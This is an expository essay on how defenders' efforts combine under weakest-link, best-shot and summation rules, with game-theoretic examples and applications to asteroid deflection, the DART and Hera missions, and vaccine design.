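# Weakest-Link, Best-Shot and Summation Tasks in the Defence of Civilization

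## Defence as a shared good, and three ways efforts combine

Weakest-link, best-shot and summation are three rules for how the separate efforts of many defenders combine into one level of protection. Under a weakest-link rule the smallest effort decides the result, under a best-shot rule the largest does, and under a summation rule every effort adds to a total. The names come from public economics, the study of goods that people enjoy in common, and economists have since applied them to military alliances, counter-terrorism, computer security and natural disasters. The rule that governs a task strongly influences who contributes to it and whether one very capable defender would do better than many ordinary ones.

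### Protection as a public good

A public good is a benefit that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not diminish. Defence is a standard example, and *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1967) begins with it. A spacecraft that deflects an asteroid saves both the people who paid for the launch and those who refused to. Saving a second country does not reduce the protection of the first.

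This creates a temptation to free ride, which means to enjoy protection that others pay for while contributing little or nothing. Free riding can leave a good unsupplied, or it can leave one defender paying for all of it. Suppose that four towns lie along a river, and that a flood-warning station would cost $3 million and spare each town $2 million of damage. A town that paid for the station alone would lose $1 million, so no town builds it, although the four together would come out $5 million ahead. If one of the towns were richer and would be spared $4 million, it would have reason to build the station by itself, and the other three would get their warnings for free.

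Economists describe such situations with two benchmarks. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no defender gains by changing its own choice alone. In the first version of the story, nobody building the station is a Nash equilibrium. The social optimum is the set of contributions that maximises total benefits minus total costs, which in that version means building the station.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the general form. Varian had computer systems in mind, where reliability depends on the care of many programmers and administrators, but the notation fits any defence. Defender i puts in effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and gains a value vᵢ if the defence holds. A function F turns the separate efforts into one effective level, and a second function P turns that level into a probability of success. With two defenders, the first one's expected payoff is

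P(F(x₁, x₂)) · v₁ − c₁x₁

and the payoff to both together is

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · (v₁ + v₂) − c₁x₁ − c₂x₂.

The first defender, deciding alone, leaves v₂ out of the sum, and how much harm this does depends on F. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called F the social composition function. It is now more commonly called the aggregation technology. Sandler (2006) connects the two terms in a survey of its uses in defence economics, including burden sharing in alliances and the control of weapon proliferation.

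### The island and the city wall

Economists had usually taken F to be a plain sum, so that a unit of effort counted the same whoever supplied it. Hirshleifer's 1983 paper challenged that habit with a story about a low-lying island called Anarchia. As Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells it, each inhabitant can build a dyke against the rising sea, and the protection that all of them get equals the height of the lowest dyke. Once the water passes that point the whole island floods. A blog post, *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), puts four landowners on the island: if Carl builds low, it makes no difference that Andy has built high, because Andy's land floods from Carl's side. Writing gᵢ for the contribution of defender i and G for the resulting level of protection, the weakest-link rule is

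G = min(g₁, …, gₙ).

Brooks collects other examples from the literature, such as a convoy that crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship and a chain bridge with one person responsible for each link.

Hirshleifer's opposite case is the best shot. It arises when the community needs one success of overwhelming importance and anybody's effort might achieve it. Asteroid defence fits, since a single successful interception protects everyone, as *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), in Econ Focus, a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, explains. The rule is

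G = max(g₁, …, gₙ).

The same article gives the reduction of greenhouse gases as its example of the older summation rule,

G = g₁ + … + gₙ.

One country's cuts help, but other countries can undo them by continuing to pollute.

Varian shows all three rules with city walls. If a city has one wall and its strength depends on the builders' combined labour, the sum matters. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can come over at the lowest point, the minimum matters. And if the city has several walls, one behind another, perhaps only the highest matters. So "building a wall" has no aggregation technology of its own. The rule depends on how the work is divided and on what the threat does when it arrives. *The Economics of Information Security* makes the minimum case more personal: when each family must maintain and guard its own stretch during a siege, the city is as safe as the laziest and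 most cowardly family makes it. (An enemy who picks the stretch to attack raises further problems, and *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds a separate "weakest target" game to the three classical ones.)

If three defenders contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, the level of protection is 2 under the weakest-link rule, 16 under summation and 9 under best shot. If the middle defender adds one more unit, the total rises to 17, but the minimum and maximum stay the same, so the extra unit is wasted under those two rules. If instead a weaker fourth defender joins and contributes 1 unit, protection falls to 1 under the weakest-link rule, rises to 17 under summation and stays at 9 under best shot.

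Brooks argues that the minimum rule fits the island badly, because nothing stops a worried islander from building a dyke around his own land. Suppose two people divide a square island down the middle. Each has a sea front equal to two sides of the square, and the border between them is as long as one side. If a dyke along one side costs one unit, an islander can protect his sea front for two units or enclose his property completely for three. Once he has enclosed it, he is protected even if his neighbour neglects the sea dyke. The neighbour can then use the inner dyke as well and needs to build only along the sea, at a cost of two. Building separately costs five units in total, while a common dyke of the same height around the whole shore costs four. On this account, the islanders cooperate partly to save money, whereas in the standard story they gain only from matching each other's efforts.

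The objection is a good one, and it narrows the class of weakest-link tasks. The minimum rule holds only where defenders cannot seal themselves off from one another's failures, or would have to give up too much to do so. A defender's position can also weaken the rule. *Flooding and the weak link game* describes a stream that several landowners must keep clear of debris. A blockage floods only the land upstream of it, so each owner depends on all the owners further downstream, and the one nearest the sea depends on nobody else.

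### Between the extremes

Few real tasks fit any of the three formulas exactly. Water may come over the lowest dyke slowly enough for the neighbours to pump some of it out, and a second asteroid interceptor has some value in case the first one misses. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, offers one way to describe tasks that fall between the minimum and the sum. He ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight for its rank, and adds the results. Weights of 1, 1, 1 give the ordinary sum, and weights of 1, 0, 0 give the weakest link. With descending weights of 1, ½ and ¼, for example, contributions of 2, 5 and 9 give 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75.

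A more general treatment comes from Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*. They use a formula that economists know as the CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The β's are positive weights, one for each defender. The parameter ρ (rho) governs how easily one defender's effort can stand in for another's. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, G approaches the smallest contribution. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, and as ρ grows without limit G approaches the largest contribution. If every weight is 1/n, the result at ρ = 1 is the average, and G climbs steadily from the minimum to the maximum as ρ increases:

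| ρ | Type of task | Protection from 2, 5 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | weakest link (minimum) | 2 |
| −10 | weaker link | 2.2 |
| −1 | weaker link | 3.7 |
| 1 | average | 5.3 |
| 2 | better shot | 6.1 |
| 10 | better shot | 8.1 |
| +∞ | best shot (maximum) | 9 |

A *weaker-link* task has ρ below 1. Every contribution adds some protection, but an extra unit from a low contributor adds more than one from a high contributor. At ρ = −1 in the table, a small increase by the defender who gives 2 raises protection about twenty times as much as the same increase by the defender who gives 9. A *better-shot* task has ρ above 1, so an extra unit from a high contributor adds more. At ρ = 2, a small increase by the largest contributor raises protection four and a half times as much as the same increase by the smallest.

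Weaker-link tasks divide further by the sign of ρ, and the difference is important for defence. When ρ is negative, each defender still has a veto, because one who contributes nothing brings the whole level to zero. When ρ is between 0 and 1, no defender has a veto. For example, contributions of 0, 5 and 9 at ρ = ½ still produce a level of about 3.

If every β equals 1, the formula gives the true sum, 16, at ρ = 1, but the level no longer rises steadily with ρ. It is about 44 at ρ = ½ and 10.5 at ρ = 2, and then falls towards 9 as ρ increases further. The averaged version is better for comparing rules with a fixed group of defenders, but it misleads when the group grows. A fourth defender who brings 1 unit lowers the average from 5.3 to 4.25, even though that defender would help a little in a real summation task.

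A threshold task succeeds only if the combined level reaches a fixed height, and anything less is worthless. In Varian's notation, the threshold is in P, which jumps from near 0 to near 1 at the critical level, while F can still be any of the rules above. Varian assumes instead that P rises smoothly, with each unit adding less than the last. Suppose the task needs 12 and the three contributions add up to 16, so the defenders succeed. Without the smallest contribution they would have 14 and still succeed, but without the middle one they would have 11 and fail completely. A summation task with a threshold can therefore give some defenders a veto and leave others with no influence, which a plain sum never does.

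### Guardians, shields and the places they defend

A defence task has civilizational scale when failure would kill or ruin a large part of humanity, or destroy institutions on which people everywhere depend, with no assurance of recovery. The scale depends on how far the harm would reach, not on the size of the place where it begins. A leak from one laboratory therefore qualifies if the pathogen could spread around the world, while a terrible flood in one river valley does not. Because the harm would reach everyone, protection against it is a public good for everyone and is subject to free riding.

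The two extreme ways to organize such tasks are a *single guardian* and a *plural shield*. A single guardian is one defender, either a human institution or an AI, that is responsible for a task everywhere. A plural shield consists of many separate defenders whose combined efforts protect everyone, as when each country runs its own disease surveillance. Defenders count as separate only if they make their own decisions, so an agency with fifty thousand employees is a single guardian if one leadership directs them, and so are a thousand copies of an AI system that act on one set of instructions.

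The number of defenders can differ from the number of places they have to defend. On Anarchia the two are equal, since each landowner has one stretch of shore. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* reports a two-player experiment in which one defender holds an entire network, such as a power grid or a pipeline system, and the failure of any single component may disable all of it. That defender has nobody to free ride on but has as many weak points as a crowd of owners would.

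Suppose the contributions of 2, 5 and 9 are the heights of three equally long dykes, and one water board takes over from the three owners. If height costs the same everywhere, the board can spread the same 16 units evenly and raise the lowest point from 2 to 5.3 at no extra cost. Unified control removes the mismatch between the owners, but the shore is just as long, and the island will still flood if the board neglects one stretch.

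## Who contributes when defenders decide separately

A defender who decides alone adds effort until the next unit would cost more than it brings in. Varian's model applies that calculation to each defender in turn. The slope of the success probability P, written P′, is the extra chance of success that one more unit of effort buys. If nobody else helped, defender i would stop at the effort x where

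vᵢP′(x) = cᵢ,

which is the point where a slightly better chance is worth exactly what it costs. Call this the defender's stand-alone effort. Each unit buys less than the one before, so the stand-alone effort is larger for a defender with a higher benefit-cost ratio, vᵢ/cᵢ, the value it places on success divided by its cost per unit.

For example, let P(F) = 1 − e^(−F). No effort means certain failure, and each unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining risk. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) uses the same exponential shape for the risk in a weakest-link security game. Defender 1 gains 10 if the defence holds, defender 2 gains 4, and each gives up 1 per unit of effort. The slope of P is e^(−F), so the stand-alone effort is ln(v/c), the natural logarithm of the benefit-cost ratio. For defender 1 this is ln 10, or 2.30 units, which gives a 0.90 chance of success. For defender 2 it is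 ln 4, or 1.39 units, which gives a 0.75 chance.

### Summation: the keenest defender pays for everything

When efforts add up, each defender supplies the difference between its own stand-alone level and the other's effort, or nothing if that difference is negative. Defender 1's best response is therefore the larger of 2.30 − x₂ and zero, and defender 2's is the larger of 1.39 − x₁ and zero.

Suppose each defender begins by contributing 1 unit. Defender 2 needs only 0.39 on top of its partner's contribution, so it cuts back to that amount. Defender 1 still wants a total of 2.30, so it goes up to 1.91. That is more than defender 2 would have supplied alone, so defender 2 drops to zero and defender 1 raises its contribution to 2.30. This is the only Nash equilibrium. In general, the defender with the highest benefit-cost ratio supplies everything and the others free-ride.

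The social optimum counts both defenders' gains, so it sets 14e^(−F) = 1, which gives 2.64 units and a 0.93 chance of success. The equilibrium falls short because defender 1 ignores the 4 that defender 2 stands to gain, but the shortfall does little harm in this example. The combined payoff is 10.30 in equilibrium, compared with 10.36 at the optimum. The gap between the two defenders' payoffs is much larger than this loss. Defender 2 receives 3.60 while contributing nothing, and defender 1 receives 6.70 after subtracting its contribution.

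A larger loss arises when the defender with the highest benefit-cost ratio does not have the lowest unit cost. If defender 2's cost falls to 0.5 per unit, its ratio rises to 8, still below defender 1's 10, so defender 1 continues to supply all the protection at twice defender 2's unit cost. At the optimum, defender 2 would supply 3.33 units at a cost of 1.67, providing more protection than defender 1 now does at a cost of 2.30. This is the case for making the defender with the lowest unit cost liable for failures.

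This complete free riding depends on the assumption that every unit of effort costs a defender the same amount. If an effort of x instead cost x²/2, so that each unit cost more than the last, defender 1 would supply 1.40 and defender 2 would supply 0.56. The keener defender would still supply most of the effort, but defender 2 would also contribute because its first units would cost it less than the benefit it gained from them.

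### Weakest link: matching, at any level up to a limit

Under the weakest-link rule, effort above the other defender's level adds no protection. Defender 1's best response is to match defender 2's effort up to a limit of 2.30, and defender 2's is to match defender 1's up to 1.39. Any pair of equal efforts from 0 to 1.39 is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If both supply 0.5, neither gains by raising its effort alone, because the minimum would not change, and neither gains by reducing it, because the lost protection would outweigh the effort saved. Zero effort by both is also an equilibrium, even though the defence then certainly fails.

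In the highest of these equilibria, each defender puts in 1.39, the chance of success is 0.75, and both are better off than in any of the others. Varian therefore considers it the natural one to expect, as Hirshleifer did before him. But the defenders have to trust each other to reach it, because if one puts in 1.39 and the other puts in nothing, the effort protects nobody. Cornes and Hartley doubt the prediction for this sort of reason, and they note that laboratory evidence has not supported it.

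Hirshleifer used the weakest-link rule to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. When a community's survival depends on everyone doing their duty, a shirker cannot rely on the others' efforts. This explains well why people keep contributing once everyone is doing so. It explains less well how they come to contribute, because in the model it is just as stable for everyone to give up.

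Even the best equilibrium falls short of the optimum when the defenders differ. Raising the minimum by one unit now takes a unit from each of them, so the optimum sets 14e^(−x) = 2, which gives 1.95 units each and a 0.86 chance of success. Defender 2 stops at 1.39 because it considers only its own stake of 4. Going on to 1.95 would lower its payoff from 1.61 to 1.48 but raise defender 1's from 6.11 to 6.63, so both could gain if defender 1 paid defender 2 to do more. A court could also bring about the optimum by holding careless defenders liable for negligence. The optimal chance of success is lower than the 0.93 under summation because both defenders have to supply every unit of protection.

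### Best shot: one defender acts, but perhaps the wrong one

Only one defender contributes in equilibrium when the largest effort decides the result, because a second, smaller effort adds nothing. Varian treats this case as equivalent to summation in the 2002 workshop version of his paper, which he later published as a conference paper and a book chapter, and says that the defender with the highest benefit-cost ratio will contribute. In the example, defender 1 would then contribute 2.30 units, which is an equilibrium. Defender 2 gets 3.60 without contributing, so it has no reason to start.

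There is another Nash equilibrium, in which the less motivated defender does the work and everybody has a worse chance of success. Suppose defender 2 supplies its stand-alone 1.39 units. If defender 1 supplies nothing, it has a 0.75 chance of success, which is worth 7.50 to it. If it acts, the best it can do is supply 2.30 units, for a payoff of 9.00 − 2.30 = 6.70, so it prefers to free-ride. When defender 1 supplies nothing, defender 2 has no better choice than 1.39 units.

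This outcome cannot occur under summation, because defenders can add to each other's efforts. Defender 1 could add 0.92 units to the 1.39 already in place and raise the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.90, an improvement worth 1.50 to it at a cost of 0.92. Under best shot, those 0.92 units would achieve nothing because they would be a separate effort, smaller than defender 2's. Similarly, an asteroid interceptor that gets two-fifths of the way to its target does not finish the job of one that got three-fifths of the way. To get the same improvement under best shot, defender 1 would have to duplicate defender 2's work and provide the full 2.30 units itself, which would cost more than the 1.50 it would gain.

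The worse equilibrium exists only if the less motivated defender does enough to satisfy the other. In the example defender 1 will tolerate anything above about 1.11 units. If defender 2 valued success at 3 instead of 4, it would supply 1.10 and defender 1 would just prefer to take over. With this P and equal costs, the general condition is that

v₂/c₂ ≥ (v₁/c₁) / (1 + ln(v₁/c₁)),

which comes to about 3.03 when defender 1's ratio is 10. So defenders do not have to be nearly identical for the wrong one to end up with the task.

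Cornes and Hartley reach the same conclusion in a model where players divide their income between private consumption and the public good. For each player who would contribute enough to satisfy all the others, there is one equilibrium in which that player alone contributes. In their two-player example, either player may be the one who pays if neither has more than twice the other's income; otherwise, only the richer one pays. They also show, for the same kind of preferences, that there are still several equilibria when the rule is close to best shot but not exactly the maximum. The omission in Varian's text is therefore substantive.

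| Task | Outcome | Effort | Chance of success | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | equilibrium | 2.30 from defender 1 | 0.90 | 10.30 |
| Summation | optimum | 2.64 in total | 0.93 | 10.36 |
| Weakest link | worst equilibrium | none | 0 | 0 |
| Weakest link | best equilibrium | 1.39 from each | 0.75 | 7.73 |
| Weakest link | optimum | 1.95 from each | 0.86 | 8.11 |
| Best shot | better equilibrium | 2.30 from defender 1 | 0.90 | 10.30 |
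| Best shot | worse equilibrium | 1.39 from defender 2 | 0.75 | 9.11 |
| Best shot | optimum | 2.64 from one defender | 0.93 | 10.36 |

With two defenders, free riding by the less interested one does almost no harm. The large losses come from settling on a bad equilibrium when a better one is available, though this changes as the number of defenders grows.

### Adding identical defenders

Now suppose there are n defenders, each of whom gains 10 from success and gives up 1 per unit of effort. Under summation, the equilibrium total stays at 2.30 for any n, because no defender gains by adding effort once the total reaches that level. How they split it is indeterminate. The optimal total rises with n, because each unit of effort benefits all n defenders. It is ln(10n), or 3.00 units for two defenders, 4.61 for ten and 6.91 for a hundred. With a hundred defenders, the risk of failure is one in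 ten when they act separately, compared with one in a thousand at the optimum.

Under the weakest-link rule, a new identical defender adds as much to the cost of raising the minimum as to the benefit, so the optimum and the best equilibrium both stay at 2.30 units each. Varian shows that the two coincide for any number of identical defenders. This fits Hirshleifer's finding that underprovision is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation. But Hirshleifer's finding holds only when the defenders are fairly alike. In the example with gains of 10 and 4, the best weakest-link equilibrium supplied only 71% of the optimal effort, compared with 87% under summation.

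It also needs the defenders to reach the best equilibrium, and a result from Cornes and Hartley makes that look fragile in large groups. They let ρ in the CES formula fall towards its weakest-link limit. There is a single equilibrium for each ρ, and it approaches a weakest-link equilibrium that is worse than the best one and gets lower as the number of players grows. This happens because, when n defenders contribute equally and the rule is even slightly smoother than a strict minimum, one defender's extra unit raises the combined level by only 1/n of a unit. Each defender therefore compares the full cost of an extra unit with 1/n of the benefit of raising the combined level by a full unit.

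Applied to this example, that comparison gives an effort of ln(10/n) for each of n defenders. Two defenders would supply 1.61 each, five would supply 0.69 each, and ten would supply nothing. This problem does not appear under the pure minimum, which assumes that a defender who cuts back slightly lowers the whole level by the same amount.

In a best-shot task, larger numbers cause a different problem. One of the n defenders should act, and any of them could, but nothing determines which one. If they cannot agree, each may choose its effort partly at random, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Group efforts when performance is determined by the "best shot"*, study the equilibrium in which all active contributors randomise in the same way, and show that adding contributors tends to lower both individual efforts and the resulting level of the good. With gains of 10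 and costs of 1, a pair of defenders succeeds with probability 0.81, and a group of ten with probability 0.70. In the larger group, each member does nothing 77% of the time, and nobody acts 8% of the time.

| Chance of success with identical defenders | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation, equilibrium | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Summation, optimum | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium and optimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
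| Nearly weakest link, equilibrium | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best shot, everyone randomising alike | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Best shot, optimum | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The best-shot figures are based on the assumption that every defender knows the others' costs. Barbieri and Malueg find that when each defender knows only its own cost, each member of a larger group still contributes less at any given cost, but equilibrium payoffs are higher. Presumably this is because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can do the task easily.

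### Adding unequal defenders

Real defenders differ in how keen they are to contribute, which makes the size of the group matter in another way. Under summation, the keenest defender sets the level of protection, while under the weakest-link rule the least keen defender sets the ceiling. A larger group is likely to include both keener and less keen defenders. Varian concludes that as the group grows, systems become more reliable under summation and less reliable under the weakest-link rule.

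To gauge the size of the effect, suppose each defender's stand-alone effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The efforts of n defenders are then n random points on a line, which cut it into n + 1 pieces of equal average length. The expected minimum is 1/(n + 1), and the expected maximum is n/(n + 1). With four defenders these are 0.2 and 0.8, and with ninety-nine they are 0.01 and 0.99. Best shot also follows the maximum if the keenest defender acts, but as the two-defender example showed, a less keen defender may act instead.

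Under the weakest-link rule, adding one defender with little to gain can sharply reduce the chance of success. Suppose a third defender, who gains only 2 from success, joins the original pair. Under summation the equilibrium does not change, since the newcomer free-rides like defender 2. Under the weakest-link rule the best equilibrium falls to the newcomer's stand-alone effort of 0.69, and the chance of success drops from 0.75 to 0.50. At the optimum, the chance of success falls only from 0.86 to 0.81, because the optimum depends on the average ratio of costs to benefits across the group, not on the worst ratio. If the newcomer gained 1 or less, it would contribute nothing, and a weakest-link defence would fail.

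A defender can also lower its own stake by insuring itself. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) extends Varian's framework to many players and lets each one divide its spending between protection, which everyone shares, and self-insurance, mainly illustrated by data backups, which limits only its own losses. The payoff formula multiplies the benefit of protection by the amount a player still stands to lose, so a player who has insured half of its loss has half as much reason to protect the system. In the two-defender example, if defender 2 insured half of its loss, its stake would fall from 4 to 2, and the best weakest-link equilibrium would fall to 0.50, just as if the third defender had joined. Insuring would be prudent for defender 2, but much of the harm from the weaker protection would fall on defender 1.

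The same logic suggests that helping a strong defender is useless in a weakest-link task, but only when everyone knows who the weakest defender is. If defender 1's costs fell by half, defender 2 would still stop at 1.39. For the case where each player's cost is private, Barbieri and Malueg (2019) find in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest-link” public goods* that an improvement in even one player's likely costs benefits all of them, at least in the best equilibrium. A plausible reason is that any player might turn out to be the weak one, so lower likely costs for one make it safer for the others to contribute. Barbieri and Malueg also find that making the players more alike can lower payoffs.

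### Who moves first

So far the defenders have chosen at the same time. Varian also considers the case where one commits first and the other observes this and responds. Under summation, this gives the first mover an advantage. In the example, suppose defender 1 goes first. If it supplies 2.30 units, its payoff is 6.70, as before. If it commits to supplying nothing, defender 2 supplies 1.39 units and defender 1 gets a payoff of 7.50. Defender 1 therefore free-rides, and the chance of success falls from 0.90 to 0.75. Contributing a small amount would not help defender 1, because defender 2 would reduce its own contribution by the same amount.

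If defender 2 goes first, it supplies nothing and defender 1 supplies the usual 2.30. Varian finds that, for summation tasks in general, sequential choice never gives more reliability than simultaneous choice and sometimes gives less. He advises having the defender with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first. That defender will free-ride, but it would have done so anyway, and the other defender then has nobody to shift the task onto.

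The harmful order does harm only if defender 1 can commit to its first choice. If defender 1 could return after defender 2 had built, it would want to add the missing 0.92 units, and defender 2, expecting this, would have built nothing. A government can commit itself by cancelling a programme and disbanding its staff, but merely announcing that it will not pay may not be enough. Defender 2 also gains more from going first than defender 1 does (1.99 against 0.80), so if the two bid for the first move, defender 2 would win and the safer order would result. Laboratory results are also milder than the theory predicts. *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) found lower provision under sequential choice in one version of the game, but not the predicted advantage for first movers. Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) found that subjects who could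 choose their timing avoided the harmful order.

Under best shot, the order of moves determines which of the two equilibria occurs. If defender 1 can commit first, it leaves the task to defender 2 and the probability of success is 0.75. If defender 2 can commit first, defender 1 has to act and the probability is 0.90. This case differs from summation, although Varian again treats the two as the same. Simultaneous choice under best shot can already end in the worse equilibrium, so letting the less interested defender move first can improve the outcome.

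In a weakest-link task, it helps if defenders act in turn. The first knows that the second will match its contribution up to a limit, so it can safely contribute 1.39 and would gain nothing by contributing less. Either order leads to the best equilibrium and rules out all the lower ones, including the one where neither contributes. This works only if the second defender can see what the first has done, which is easier with a dyke than with laboratory security.

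## Tasks that one capable defender can do for everyone

Asteroid deflection is close to a pure best-shot task, or what the economist Scott Barrett calls a "single best effort" good. According to Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, one state can supply such a good and, to a lesser extent, has an incentive to do so, because its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. A country that stood to lose a trillion dollars in an impact would have reason to spend ten billion on preventing it, even if nobody else paid anything.

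According to Anomaly, such goods still tend to be undersupplied because leaders would rather leave the expense to another state that can afford it. This requires at least two capable states, since a state that knows it is the only one able to act can't expect another to do so.

### A test on a real asteroid

NASA tested asteroid deflection on 26 September 2022 with its DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) mission. A spacecraft of about 570 kilograms flew at roughly 22,500 kilometres an hour into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. Before the impact, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos, and NASA had decided that a change of 73 seconds would count as success. Two weeks after the impact, NASA (2022) reported that the orbit was 32 minutes shorter, give or take 2 minutes. Later measurements put the change at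 33 minutes.

Much of the push came from rock that the impact threw backwards. The momentum enhancement factor is the momentum the asteroid gained divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought, so a factor of 1 would mean that the debris added nothing. Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026), in *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection*, measured the change in the pair's path around the Sun and found a factor of 2.0 ± 0.3, which means the debris roughly doubled the push. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, reconstructed the debris cloud from images and got 2.13 ± 0.19 for Dimorphos. In their representative simulation, debris moving faster than one metre per second made up 4% of the ejected mass but supplied 71% of the extra push. The effect of a hit therefore depends heavily on how the surface breaks up,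 which is hard to predict for an asteroid that nobody has visited.

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to find out what the impact had done. ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) describes a crater that spans the whole width of Dimorphos and has flattened the face that DART struck. The rest of the surface looks much as it did in 2022, but Dimorphos is tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across are orbiting the asteroid pair. *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Hera should move closer in December 2026 and release two small satellites in January 2027, partly to study the interior of Dimorphos.

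A single spacecraft like DART would have to hit a solitary asteroid like Dimorphos almost thirty years before the expected impact to turn a dead-centre strike on Earth into a near miss. Makadia and colleagues found that DART changed the speed of the whole Didymos system by 11.7 micrometres per second. Didymos is about 200 times as massive as its moon Dimorphos, according to National Geographic's *In a first, NASA changed an asteroid’s orbit around the sun*, so the same impulse would change the speed of the solitary asteroid by about 2.4 millimetres per second. The change of speed also alters the length of each orbit, which on a roughly circular path makes the displacement grow about three times as fast as the speed alone would suggest. The asteroid would therefore shift by some 220 kilometres a year, and it would have to shift by about Earth's radius, 6,400 kilometres, to miss.

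With only ten years of warning, the defenders would need about three times the push. They could use a heavier spacecraft or send several, because successive pushes add up. Three spacecraft that each deliver a third of the necessary push can succeed together, although any that never reach the asteroid contribute nothing. The shorter the warning, the more deflection resembles a summation task with a threshold, and the more it matters that someone has been looking for asteroids.

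### Who pays

The United States pays for most of this work. DART cost $324.5 million, according to Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022). ESA led Hera, and Japan supplied an infrared camera for it. Italy supplied a small satellite that photographed DART's impact. Measuring Didymos's orbit around the Sun relied on volunteer amateur astronomers, who timed the asteroid passing in front of stars.

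The United States has a less impressive record on detection. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but provided no money for the search. Dreier (2019) recounts in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that NASA spent less than $4 million a year on it for the next five years. By 2019 the planetary defence budget had reached $150 million, most of it for DART, and astronomers had found about 40% of the objects. Five years after the deadline, the share was 44%, according to David in *NASA or the Space Force*.

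NASA is relying mainly on NEO Surveyor to finish the survey. David expected this infrared space telescope to launch no earlier than September 2027, and NASA was still developing it in October (NASA 2026). A shortage of funds forced NASA to revise its plans, and the estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The telescope would need to operate for 10 to 12 years to meet the target, so the survey would be finished in 2037 at the earliest.

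Dreier's account also suggests that a state's motive to defend itself doesn't fully explain when it funds a defence. The case for searching for asteroids was as good in 2005 as it was ten years later. Dreier links two of the large increases in funding to plans for sending astronauts to an asteroid, and suggests that Congress took up DART early because a laboratory in Maryland needed a new planetary mission. These are inferences from timing, but they fit the long delay, which the size of the threat explains poorly. A country may stand to gain far more than a defence costs and still fund it only when someone in government has another use for the money, which leaves everyone else dependent on that country's budget politics.

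### Vaccine design

Designing a vaccine is also a task that one capable defender can do for everyone, because other countries can copy a formula that works. But the designer can use a patent to keep others from copying it, so the design is a public good only if the designer shares it. Manufacturing the doses and getting them to people are separate tasks. The prospect of sales gives companies a reason to design vaccines, but nobody expects sales from deflecting an asteroid.

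A second vaccine is often worth having even when the first one works. Arce and Sandler (2001) use polio as an example in *Transnational public goods*. Jonas Salk's vaccine contains inactivated virus, while Albert Sabin's contains live, weakened virus and can be swallowed. Whichever vaccine counts as the best effort, the other brought further benefits. Arce and Sandler therefore class the development of medicines as a better-shot task rather than a pure best-shot one.

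### Everyone waits

When several defenders could do the job, each may hold back in the hope that another will act. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Each of n defenders either acts and loses c, or waits. If at least one acts, all of them gain v, which is larger than c. If nobody acts, they all get nothing.

Suppose that each defender waits with the same probability q. A defender who acts receives v − c for certain. A defender who waits receives v unless all n − 1 others wait too, so its expected payoff is v(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). Defenders will randomise only if the two choices are equally good, which means that

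v − c = v(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), and so q = (c/v)^(1/(n−1)).

The probability that all n of them wait is qⁿ, or

(c/v)^(n/(n−1)).

If acting costs a tenth of what success is worth, the results are as follows.

| Defenders | Chance that a given defender acts | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 10 | 22.6% | 7.7% | 22.6% | 69.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | 23.0% | 67.2% |

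Adding defenders makes failure more likely, although the risk never exceeds c/v, which is 10% here. No matter how many there are, each defender expects v − c, the same as if it were alone and did the work itself.

The formula assumes that the defenders are identical and know it, that they choose once and at the same time, and that any attempt succeeds. It also assumes that they all randomise in the same way, although in other equilibria one particular defender acts and the rest wait. An asteroid threat would violate most of these assumptions. Few states can launch a deflection mission, their means differ greatly, and they could watch one another's preparations for years. The 7.7% figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that humanity would let an asteroid hit.

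The temptation to delay carries over. Since displacement builds up with time, halving the time left doubles the push needed. Suppose the cost doubles too, so that c/v rises from 0.1 to 0.2 after one halving and to 0.4 after two. If ten defenders faced their single choice only at that later stage, the chance that nobody acts would be 17% at a ratio of 0.2 and 36% at 0.4.

### Choosing who acts

Naming a responsible defender in advance solves the problem, and nobody has to enforce the appointment. The others wait because they expect the named defender to act. The named defender expects them to wait, and acts because v is larger than c. It therefore has to be a defender for whom v is larger than c, and preferably the keenest one, since a defender who does less can otherwise end up with a best-shot task.

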